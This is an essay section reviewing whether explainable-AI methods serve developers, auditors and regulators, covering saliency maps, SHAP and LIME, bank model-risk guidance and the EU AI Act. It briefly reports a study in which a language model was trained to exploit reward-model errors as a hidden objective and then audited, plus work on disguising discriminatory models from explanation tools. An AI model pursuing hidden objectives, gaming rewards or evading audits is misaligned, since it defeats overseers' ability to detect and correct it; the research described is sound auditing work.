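The best-known success for developers comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he couldn't see them. Researchers now use his name for any model that gets the right answers from an unintended cue.

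Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a neural network and a model using an older technique called Fisher vectors, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They did about equally well on horses. The network's average precision was 81.6 and the older model's was 80.5, on a 100-point scale that measures how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones. Anyone choosing between them on those scores would have had no reason to worry about either.

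The researchers then produced saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that several of them had helped to develop. It works backwards through a model and divides the output among the pixels. The maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while those for the older model often highlighted a small copyright watermark in the lower left corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark, and the people who assembled the collection had not noticed.

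The researchers tested the map by editing images. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model classified it as a horse. Removing the mark hardly changed the neural network's answer. An explanation can help a developer in this way by suggesting where to look. The researchers could check the suggestion because they had the model and the images, which a refused loan applicant does not have.

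The same model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. When it was shown a shipwreck on dry land, its output counted strongly against a boat and favoured an aeroplane. Another network had learned to play a pinball video game to a very high score. Its maps did not highlight the flippers, so the researchers watched its games more closely and found that it was nudging the virtual table to make the ball roll back and forth over the same switch for ever.

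Other developers have had similar help on a smaller scale. A company in Bhatt and colleagues' study builds systems that detect drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers discovered from heat maps that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, since people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Explanations also helped the graduate students in Ribeiro's study notice that a wolf detector relied on snow, although the researchers had planted that fault.

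Still, the people who found the watermark were experts in the method that revealed it. They did not test whether an ordinary engineer would have spotted it, and they describe inspecting heat maps one by one as laborious and costly. They had also looked through heat maps for all twenty categories of object and missed a flaw in their own neural network. The network accepted only square images, so they had filled out the edges of each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. Around an aeroplane, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as a sign of an aeroplane.

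They found it only with a second tool, which sorts the heat maps for a category into clusters so a person can examine a few typical cases. For horses, the older model's maps fell into four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the watermark in upright pictures, and the watermark in wide pictures. For aeroplanes, the neural network's maps formed unusually distinct clusters, which led the researchers to the blue strips. The company with the driver videos needed something like this, because its engineers could study the maps for one video but had about 100 million frames. It considered clustering, but people would still have needed to label every cluster.

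### When developers don't know what to look for

A few striking discoveries can't show how often saliency maps reveal a fault or how often they point to one that isn't there. Julius Adebayo and his co-authors have tested this more systematically by building models with known faults and checking what the explanations show.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test that scrambles a model's internal values. They applied it to image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly did. A developer could therefore use that method on a ruined network and still see a convincing picture. In a separate test, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels, and some methods again produced much the same maps as they had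 for models trained on the correct labels.

Later work found flaws in the test but did not remove the problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), including several of the people who found the watermark, showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* that a map with no useful information can score very well on the test. They also found that it ranks methods differently from measures of faithfulness to the model's output. The test therefore gives developers a reason to avoid methods that fail badly, but not to choose the one that scores best.

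In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested explanation methods on faults that developers encounter. The methods could reveal that a model relied on the background of a picture, but could not reliably identify training examples with the wrong label. The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and to say whether each model was fit for sale. Participants saw the models' answers and saliency maps, but they relied mostly on the answers and failed to identify the defective models from the maps.

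Their next paper comes closest to the developer's real situation. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a cue they had added to the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal it to somebody who didn't know what it was. They tried feature attributions, methods that test for human concepts, and methods that pick out influential training examples. None worked well when the cue was unknown, and they did particularly badly with cues that aren't visible as an object, such as a slight background blur. Feature attributions also suggested that models depended on a cue when they did not.

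Heat maps could reveal the watermark in the horse pictures, even though nobody knew about it in advance, because it is a visible object that stays near one corner, the easiest kind of cue for them to show. A blur covers much of the picture, so highlighting pixels can't distinguish it from whatever else is there. The blue strips lie in between, and the experts missed them at first. Saliency maps therefore seem to help developers with one class of fault but falsely reassure them about others. The false alarms matter less if the developer checks each suspicion by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

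### Data scientists and their charts

These experiments concern images, but many developers work with tabular data, where explanations are usually charts like the SHAP table for the refused loan. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could use these charts. MIT Technology Review based its report that professionals misread them on this study.

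Researchers observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The participants used either SHAP or a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate effect for each feature and so are much easier to inspect than a neural network. They had to find common problems with data and models, such as missing values. The researchers concluded that the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Several of the researchers had helped to build one of the two tools, so they had no obvious motive to reach this conclusion.

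The study is strong evidence against the idea that these formats suit specialists, though it doesn't show that data scientists would have done better without the tools. The lay people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed generally understood what a SHAP chart displayed, but made mistakes when they tried to learn something else from it. Professionals had trouble understanding even what was displayed, although the two studies used different tasks and can't be compared closely.

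Even a developer who reads every chart correctly has to decide which to believe when they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as disagreement between two explanations and used the answers to define ways of measuring it. Two explanations might, for example, name different features as the most important, rank the same features differently, or give them opposite signs. The researchers then applied six popular methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four real datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. When shown such conflicts, many data scientists resolved them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

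Two explanation methods can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose a credit model rewards income up to $80,000 and ignores anything above that, and an applicant earns $120,000. A gradient-based method measures the effect of a slight change in income, which here is zero, so it gives income a score of zero. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, so if the average applicant earns $50,000, it gives income a positive score. A developer checking whether a small typing error in the income field could alter the decision needs the gradient score, while one asking why this applicant did better than most needs the SHAP score.

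Freiesleben and König would say that this is how it should be. Explanations have to be simpler than the models they explain, so each technique describes one aspect of a model and neglects the rest. They also discuss experiments in which researchers altered a model slightly to make SHAP or LIME produce whatever explanation the researchers wanted. They argue that this doesn't make the methods wrong, because somebody might fool one technique but not all of them at once, though they concede that it shows how hard the explanations are to interpret. Their defence works for a developer who knows which aspect each method describes, but Krishna and colleagues' participants often didn't know this.

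In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use statistical information, reported a more fundamental objection from a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike Luxburg. Luxburg separated cases where the person giving the explanation has a motive to mislead, such as a lender defending a refusal, from cases where everyone wants an accurate one. A developer examining his or her own model fits the second kind about as well as anyone could. Luxburg argued that even in these cases, the available guarantees hold only for models simple enough not to need them.

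Her example was an extension of SHAP that scores combinations of features as well as single ones. It describes a model completely if it covers combinations up to the size of the largest one that affects the model's output. If features act only separately, as in a generalised additive model, single scores are enough. If a model has 30 features and any of them may interact, a complete description needs scores for more than a billion combinations. Thirty single scores are readable, but each is then an average over an enormous number of different situations. A developer may still use that average to spot a feature that shouldn't matter, but can't treat it as an account of how the model works.

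Hullman had tried to get into XAI research some years earlier and given up. The machine-learning work had always struck her as "more of an academic exercise" than a serious attempt to match what people expect of a model with what it can do. This is her impression rather than a finding, but she has also interviewed practitioners about their needs.

### Research for researchers

Mechanistic interpretability is the clearest case of explanation for specialists. Its researchers study a neural network's internal activity and connections to work out what computations it has learned, and their results are generally not meant for people such as loan applicants. In 2018, Preece and colleagues described such researchers as theorists, whose main aim is to advance the science, and noted that some observers called the work "artificial neuroscience". Because the field's declared audience is researchers,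 the charge of neglecting the public doesn't apply to it, but its explanations could still serve those researchers poorly.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined how interpretability and analysis research has influenced natural language processing. They built a citation network of more than 185,000 papers, consisting of those published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cite, and the works that cite them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and read 556 papers closely. Researchers in other areas often cited papers on interpretability and analysis. Survey respondents considered this work important and said they used its findings and vocabulary.

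So this audience says it finds the explanations useful. But influence on other papers is weaker evidence of usefulness than better systems would be. Mosbach and colleagues found many new methods that grew out of interpretability findings, although the most influential papers outside the area tended to mention such findings without depending on them.

In 2025 the debate turned to practical results. Researchers had put much effort into sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many separate features in the hope that people can understand each one. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether these features helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A much simpler classifier, fitted directly to the network's activity, did better on unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team decided to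 give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it described a wider shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure progress.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. But those three teams could also search the model's training data, while the team that failed could only converse with the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

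DeepMind's test was close to what Miller and colleagues had asked for, but for a different audience. The team chose a task its intended users needed to do, compared its explanations with a simpler alternative, and published an unwelcome result. It could run the test quickly because the users were colleagues and the task had a measurable outcome. XAI researchers who said they were building for developers had the same advantages but, to judge by Langer and colleagues' list, seldom used them.

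### Judges and beneficiaries

"For ourselves" suggests that XAI researchers met their own needs and neglected everyone else's. If so, developers should have been served best, but the evidence doesn't fit this well. Saliency maps have exposed some real faults but miss others, and data scientists often misread explanatory charts or can't choose between them.

XAI researchers and working developers often have different problems, which is one reason developers weren't well served. The practitioners Bhatt and colleagues interviewed wanted methods made for the models they had. They complained that the field concentrated on deep neural networks, while many organisations still used older and simpler models. One research scientist said that many financial institutions apply kernel methods, which predate the rise of deep learning, to tables of data. General-purpose tools such as SHAP can explain those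 models, but another interviewee thought them "likely overkill", since they take a lot of computation and may approximate the model poorly.

Even the software could be awkward for developers to use. Guo, Arendt and Endert (2024), in *Explainability in JupyterLab and Beyond*, say that developers have many XAI tools and that the people a model affects have far fewer. However, developers mostly work in computational notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, while researchers usually build interactive explanation tools as separate web applications. A developer who wants to use one may have to run two programs and keep them synchronised. Guo and colleagues also examined 48 papers on interactive XAI systems from an earlier survey and found that most gave no detail about how the systems were implemented or used. They were presenting their own toolkit as the solution, so they had reason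 to stress the difficulty, but their complaint is easy to check and concerns the audience that XAI is supposed to have favoured.

The phrase is more accurate as a description of who judged the explanations. A computer can calculate every standard in the list of eight uses from the model, the input and the explanation. The organisation judges even the explanations for loan officers by whether the contributions add up to the output. That check is useful, but it doesn't measure whether loan officers make better decisions, and the equivalent standards for engineers don't measure whether the engineers found any bugs. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only examples that the researchers had picked, so there too the people who made the explanations decided what would count as success.

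The charge differs from Cooper's original complaint on this point. His programmers designed software that other people couldn't use, but they could use it themselves and enjoyed its options. XAI researchers could approve an explanation that nobody, not even a developer, had used for anything. If the field is defended on the grounds that its explanations were for developers, they still need to be tested on developers, who are much easier to recruit.

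## Whether technical explanations serve auditors and regulators

Another part of the reply to the charge is that auditors, such as risk officers and regulators, need to understand a model and can follow a technical explanation of it. The engineers in Bhatt and colleagues' study mostly used explanations to check a model before release, which is close to an audit.

A developer wants to know why a model goes wrong and can follow any hunch, while an auditor wants to know whether the model meets a set standard, such as a maximum error rate or a ban on treating women worse than men. The auditor must also decide whether to believe the evidence, because the people under audit usually supply much of it. A misleading heat map may waste a developer's afternoon, but if a company that wants approval gives it to an auditor, a bad model may go into use.

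### How banks review their models

Banks have some of the most established practices for reviewing models. For fifteen years, American banks worked from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. People still cite it, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated 17 April, replaced it with new guidance that the two agencies wrote with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On the same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

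The agencies say that the new text sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides the work of checking a model among several groups. Developers test their own model, sometimes with the staff who will use it. Validators judge whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. Internal auditors check whether the bank's whole process is rigorous, without repeating the earlier work. The guidance calls for these efforts to provide "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know enough to find faults, are independent enough to be objective, and have the standing to get the model changed.

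"Auditor" covers people with different needs. A validator who builds models for a living might use a SHAP chart to look for features that shouldn't be influencing the model. An internal auditor mainly needs to know whether anyone checked, what they found and what the bank did about it, and the chart contains none of that.

The agencies mention "interpretability measures" once in the guidance, as something that may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory, and list comparison with other models as another option. They give more space to checking predictions against what later happened. If the loan model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 71% chance of repaying, about 710 should repay. If only 550 do, the model is badly wrong, even though the contributions in every SHAP table still add up correctly.

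Explanations might help fill gaps in that check. Loans take years to go bad, but a validator who sees that a model relies heavily on a mistyped date field, for example, doesn't have to wait for the losses. Refused applicants also never get the chance to repay, so a validator can't use repayment records to check whether the bank was right to refuse them.

Explanations look most useful when a bank buys its model from another company. The agencies accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still want the bank to understand the model and have it validated. LIME and SHAP seem well suited to this, because they can work without access to a model's internals. But this is also when a vendor could most easily mislead the validator.

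### Single patients and whole models

Some of the strongest critics of explanations accept them for audits. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argue that current methods rarely help a doctor or patient judge an individual decision. But they consider the same methods "extremely useful" for developing a model, discovering new knowledge and auditing.

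One of their examples is a heat map from a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. A doctor can't tell whether the brightest part marks a cloudy patch of lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture that comes mostly from how the hospital took the image. People tend to assume that a model used the same features they would have, so the map reassures the doctor without giving much reason for confidence. Oakden-Rayner also notes that, in several studies, explanations made clinicians less likely to recognise a bad decision.

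Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to validate medical models thoroughly instead, on both their own data and outside data. They also warn lawmakers against requiring clinical models to be explainable. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) revisit such criticisms and argue that medicine needs explanations.

A heat map can mislead a doctor but help an auditor. This is probably because the doctor has to make a decision about one patient, while the auditor can look at thousands of maps and test any suspicion by editing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the watermark on the horse photos.

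An auditor usually doesn't know what fault to look for, and explanations did worst under that condition in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. An auditor can therefore use explanations to find things worth testing, but shouldn't pass a model because its explanations look sensible. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* supports this caution, finding that explanation methods in its field are unstable, inconsistent with one another and often a poor match for the model's logic.

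Two of the three critics later helped write a practical guide to auditing, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022). It suggests examining a model's errors for patterns, testing the model separately on different groups of patients, and deliberately trying to make it fail. None of these tests requires an explanation of any decision. An auditor who finds that a model misses twice as many fractures in one group has learned something important, even without knowing why.

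### When the explainer has something to hide

In the talk Hullman described, Luxburg distinguished between honest and self-interested explainers. She and her co-authors had already published a longer argument based on this distinction. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls the two situations cooperative and adversarial. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has a motive to choose an explanation that is hard to attack.

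A bank that would rather not discuss one feature in a lending decision can mention others without lying. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation algorithms to the same model's prediction about the same person and got markedly different accounts of which features mattered. Using a common type of model and a German credit dataset, they also found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual.

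The bank can also choose between models. On a set of medical data, two quite different models performed about equally well and made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. An examiner would struggle to argue that the bank should have picked the other model. The bank can further influence the explanation by choosing the comparison group, which changed the contribution of income in the refused loan example.

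Freiesleben and König defend explanation techniques on the grounds that each describes a different aspect of a model. This doesn't help an applicant who disputes a bank's decision, because the bank chooses which aspect to describe. Bordt and colleagues argue that the applicant can't appeal to the one true reason for the decision either, because there generally isn't one when the model is complicated. They show how much freedom a bank would have in choosing an explanation, but not that any bank has abused it.

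A dishonest company could go further and build a model to deceive the auditor's tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with models that made decisions purely by race or sex, using real data on reoffending, crime and credit, and then disguised them. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of real cases, which often look unlike any real person. A model that can tell the difference can discriminate against actual people while ignoring race and sex in the artificial cases.

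The trick worked well on the credit data. The original model used only the applicant's sex, but after the disguise, LIME ranked a harmless feature of the loan first for 91% of the test cases, and SHAP no longer ranked sex first for 85%. The disguise was less complete against SHAP because the altered model agreed with the original on only 80% of the test cases, compared with all of them against LIME.

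In the scenario that Slack and colleagues imagine, customers and regulators run the explanation tools themselves. An auditor therefore needs to do more than reject the company's charts and produce new ones with the same software. Other researchers have worked on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), but even a perfect defence against disguised models would leave a bank free to choose among honest explanations.

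### Testing the model directly

The disguised credit model based its decisions on sex, so an auditor could have caught it without any explanation, simply by comparing its decisions for real men and women. The disguise worked only because the explanation tools tested the model on invented people.

Bordt and colleagues turn this into general advice. To check whether an explanation reflects the model at all, an examiner must be able to send the model cases and see its decisions. With that access, she can test for whatever the law forbids without using the explanation, on data she chooses. If she can also see the code and training data, she can retrain the model with different settings or look for faults in the data. She still can't establish that the company chose the "correct" explanation, because no explanation is the correct one.

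Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless to an examiner with this access. If she finds that a bank approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap may come from differences in income, or from a feature such as part-time work that stands in for sex. An explanation method, run on real applicants' records, might suggest which features to investigate. Bordt and colleagues partly concede this when they say that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided that she designs and runs them herself. They also do not settle how much anyone can learn from a model's outputs alone.

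This fits Ghassemi and colleagues' view of audits better than it first appears. An explanation can point an auditor to a possible problem, but one that the company supplies is poor evidence that the model meets a standard. The argument that XAI serves auditors therefore holds for methods that auditors can run and check, but mostly fails for charts that companies attach to an application for approval.

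The American agencies left generative AI out of their guidance because it is new and changing quickly, and said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of it. Language models are harder to test by comparing outcomes, because they can produce an open-ended range of answers and an auditor may not know which ones to worry about. Explanations of a model's internals might therefore be more valuable.

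In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether technical explanations help auditors by asking four teams to find a language model's hidden objective. Language models often learn from a second program, called a reward model, that scores their answers during training. The researchers taught their model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to do the things it had learned reward models score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for.

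The audit was blind, because the teams knew neither the objective nor how the model had acquired it. They had to look for worrying behaviour and find its cause. The three successful teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts meant to expose the objective. The one team that could only converse with the model failed. This suggests that auditors of language models need more access than conversation provides, though one team's result can't show how often such an audit would fail.

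Anthropic had planted the fault and wanted the teams to find it. An outside auditor may face a company that wants its faults to stay hidden, and will rarely get the training data. Anthropic has since used similar methods on models it was about to sell. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that it had experimented with interpretability to understand why the model behaves as it does and to catch problems that ordinary tests might miss. In that case the company was auditing itself, and outsiders without access to the model's internals can read its conclusions but can't repeat the analysis.

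### What European law requires

Nobody can say whether technical explanations satisfy "the regulator" without knowing which rule is in question. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, contains separate duties for different readers. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness:

| Duty | Who provides it | Who receives it | What it covers |
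|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The system's supplier | Regulators and official assessors | The system's general logic, design choices, data and test results |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The system's supplier | The organisation using the system | What the system can and can't do, and how to interpret its output |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | The organisation using the system | The affected person | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

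The right in Article 86 applies to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It was added late, and when Bordt and colleagues analysed the draft in 2022, they found that it contained no general duty to explain decisions and that its main transparency rule for high-risk systems was meant to benefit the organisations using those systems.

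The duties on suppliers are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Article 86 covers only listed high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that define them apply.

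For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, suppliers will assess their own systems against the Act, so the technical documentation will be evidence from the party being audited. But the Act entitles regulators to see the data used to train and test a system, and to demand its source code if the documentation and tests aren't enough. That is close to the access Bordt and colleagues recommend, and regulators who have it don't have to depend on a supplier's explanations.

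A bank could meet any one of these duties and fail the others. Suppose the supplier of the loan model gives regulators a full account of the model's design, training data and error rates for men and women. That may be what a regulator needs, but the refused applicant still doesn't know what counted against them. The bank could tell the applicant that another $23,300 of income would have secured the loan. That might be useful to the applicant, but a regulator couldn't use it to judge whether the model treats women fairly. A loan officer needs to know when to distrust the model, for example when an applicant's income is temporarily low.

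The duties also depend on one another. The bank has to explain the decision to the applicant, but if it bought the model, only the supplier may know what the explanation should contain. If the supplier wrote its instructions for people checking the overall error rate, the bank may be unable to answer a simple question about one refusal.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people affected by certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2022, Bordt and colleagues thought the meaning of this phrase was unsettled and expected the EU's Court of Justice to decide it. In February 2025 the court ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile-phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had been used, and that a complex formula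 would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does.

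## Whether social science would have produced better explanations

The remedy, premise 6, is that XAI researchers should draw on social science and test their explanations on people. Few people dispute that claims about users need to be tested on users, so the open question is what social science would add.

The research that Miller and colleagues recommended covers how people ask for, choose and judge explanations. Why-questions usually ask why one thing is the case rather than another. In a 2021 talk, Miller gave the example of telling a fly from a beetle. Both have six legs and two wings in his table, so a good answer to "why a fly rather than a beetle?" mentions only that this insect has five eyes instead of two. People explaining an event pick one or two causes, favouring those that are close to the event, unusual or the result of human action, and let the listener fill in the rest.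 Listeners prefer explanations that are simple, relevant, consistent with what they already know and able to account for several events at once. Both sides follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which are roughly to say what you believe, say no more than the listener needs, say only what is relevant and say it well.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

How people explain things to each other doesn't settle how AI decisions should be explained. Freiesleben and König list "We Should Give People Explanations They Find Intuitive" as the fourth misconception in XAI. They distinguish an explanation of a decision, which gives the actual reasons for it, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode and the bank cites income, the applicant may be convinced, but the bank has justified the refusal without explaining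 it. Researchers who adjust their methods until the output looks right to people risk producing justifications. Freiesleben and König accept that people often justify their own actions without giving, or even knowing, their actual reasons, but they want XAI to meet a higher standard.

The 2017 paper is open to this criticism. Miller and colleagues report that people don't judge an explanation mainly by how likely it is to be true. They suggest that simpler explanations, which people more readily understand and accept, "may be more useful to establish trust" when trust is the main goal.

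In an example from Miller's talk, a patient has gained weight and feels tired and sick. Her doctor puts the chance that she has stopped exercising at 80%, that she has mononucleosis at 50%, and that she has a stomach virus at 50%. Pregnancy would account for all three symptoms, but the doctor gives it only a 15% chance. If the other three causes are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Tania Lombrozo's experiments found that people disproportionately favour simple explanations over more likely ones, so many people would probably choose pregnancy. A program that gave people the kind of explanation they like would point them to the less likely answer.

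Miller and colleagues could reply that psychology should only help a system choose which true reasons to mention. Grice's first rule already forbids saying what one doesn't believe. For the refused loan, software would first calculate how much income, open accounts and credit history each contributed, then use findings about how people select reasons to decide what to tell the applicant.

Using psychology to choose which causes to include in an explanation mostly works, but the choice needs limits that psychology doesn't supply. A program that copied people's preference for unusual causes would tend to leave out an applicant's sex, because being a woman isn't unusual, even if the model had counted it against her. The findings are safer to use as warnings. For example, a designer who knows that people give simple explanations too much credit can tell users when a more complicated one is more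 likely.

### Testing without theory

LIME is a difficult case for premise 6. Miller and colleagues praise the work behind it, even though that work scored 0 for its use of research on human explanation. LIME's inventors relied on experiments with people instead, so perhaps such testing would have been enough for other explainable AI researchers too.

However, an experiment can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of building. The experiments on LIME couldn't have shown that a doctor choosing among six treatments needs a comparison with the treatment she expected, because nobody had built an explanation of that kind. The theory of contrastive explanation suggests building one. LIME also shows only a handful of words, so its success is hardly evidence against the psychological finding that people want few causes.

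Researchers who test explanations borrow a good deal from social science. In *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence*, Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens argue that psychologists' experimental methods are crucial to progress in XAI. Shymanski and colleagues' chess experiment, for example, used empty explanations as a control, as psychologists had done before.

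This makes premise 6 easier to defend but also weaker. An experimental psychologist who had read nothing about explanation could have designed that control. The charge was that XAI researchers had neglected existing knowledge about explanation, and the value of good experimental design doesn't show that this knowledge would have helped.

### Models without intentions

Most of the research that Miller and colleagues recommend studies how people explain things, often human behaviour, to each other. Malle's theory, for example, may suit systems that pursue goals, but a credit model has no intentions. The findings about chains of events also fit a credit model badly. People tend to trace an outcome to the event closest to it, or to one that somebody could have controlled, but a credit model combines income, accounts and credit history all at once, so none is closer to the decision than the others.

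Selection is hard to transfer to explanations of models because it relies on the listener to fill in what the explainer leaves out. Someone told that a driver was texting can work out how the accident happened, but an applicant told that "open accounts" counted against them knows much less about how the model treats accounts. The people Xuan and colleagues interviewed filled such gaps with plausible guesses that were often wrong. A short explanation that would be adequate between two people may therefore mislead when it describes a statistical model.

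The best reply is that the explanations are still given to people, so findings about listeners should transfer better than findings about explainers. Some evidence supports this. Psychologists had found that people draw different inferences from a cause than from a counterfactual. Later experiments with AI systems found that causal and counterfactual explanations also differ in how well they help people understand a system's decisions and in how satisfied they leave people. But researchers still have to check each finding again on explanations of models, so the literature saves them less work than it was meant to.

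### Psychologists in DARPA's programme

DARPA's XAI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, is the nearest thing to a trial of premise 6. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, list understanding the psychology of explanation as one of three requirements for the programme's goal. DARPA chose eleven teams to develop the technology and one to study the psychology, all starting in 2017. The Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. Under the plan, developers had 18 months to demonstrate their methods on their own problems, then 30 months to compare them on common problems.

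In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey names the psychology group as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. They began with a long literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019). DARPA next wanted a computational model, but this proved too ambitious. The group instead produced descriptive models of how explanation works, which helped people on the programme design their user studies.

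This weakens the stronger version of premise 6. An engineer can use a descriptive model as a reminder that users have goals and prior beliefs, but can't use it to predict which of two explanations will work better. If a specialist group with four years of funding couldn't derive such predictions from the theories, an ordinary XAI researcher who read the same papers in 2017 probably couldn't have either.

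The programme did produce a great deal of testing. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports about 12,700 participants, of whom 1,900 had a researcher guiding them and 10,800 worked through a study alone, for example on Mechanical Turk. Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, lists these lessons among others:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that didn't.
- Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need the help.
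- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and particularly in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The claim about wrong answers is hard to reconcile with other research. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, summarise experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. People's accuracy therefore rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. Turek's slide gives no figures for his lessons and cites a report from May 2019, about halfway through the programme, so it can't resolve the disagreement.

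One project came close to what Miller and colleagues had in mind. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar cases, which software had selected using a theory of how to teach by example. According to Turek, the radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. The explanations apparently taught them about the model. That would be useful to a developer or validator, but a patient needs the radiologist to get the diagnosis right.

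Looking back in 2021, the programme's managers and lead evaluator thought that the most effective teams had combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, and that XAI should draw more on psychology. They also concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

The psychologists reached compatible conclusions. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues present the main psychological insights from XAI as a set of principles. One is that explanations should help people explain things to themselves, because users start forming their own account of a system from the first instruction they receive. At least four of the publications that Clancey lists are about how to assess AI systems or XAI research, which again suggests that psychology contributed most clearly to testing. These authors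 don't provide independent support for the charge, since Miller had been writing papers with members of the group since 2018.

None of this is a controlled comparison. DARPA didn't fund a second set of teams that worked without psychologists. It also dropped the plan to compare methods on common problems and instead let teams study a wide range of tasks, so nobody could rank their results fairly. The managers' view that mixed teams did best may be right, but those teams may also have been more talented or better organised, and the managers were judging their own programme. Teams had to run user studies as well as listen to psychologists, so even a clear success wouldn't show which of the two had helped. A proper trial would assign some teams at random to work with psychologists, have every team test its explanations, and give them all the same task and kind of user.

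### Evidence in place of recommendations

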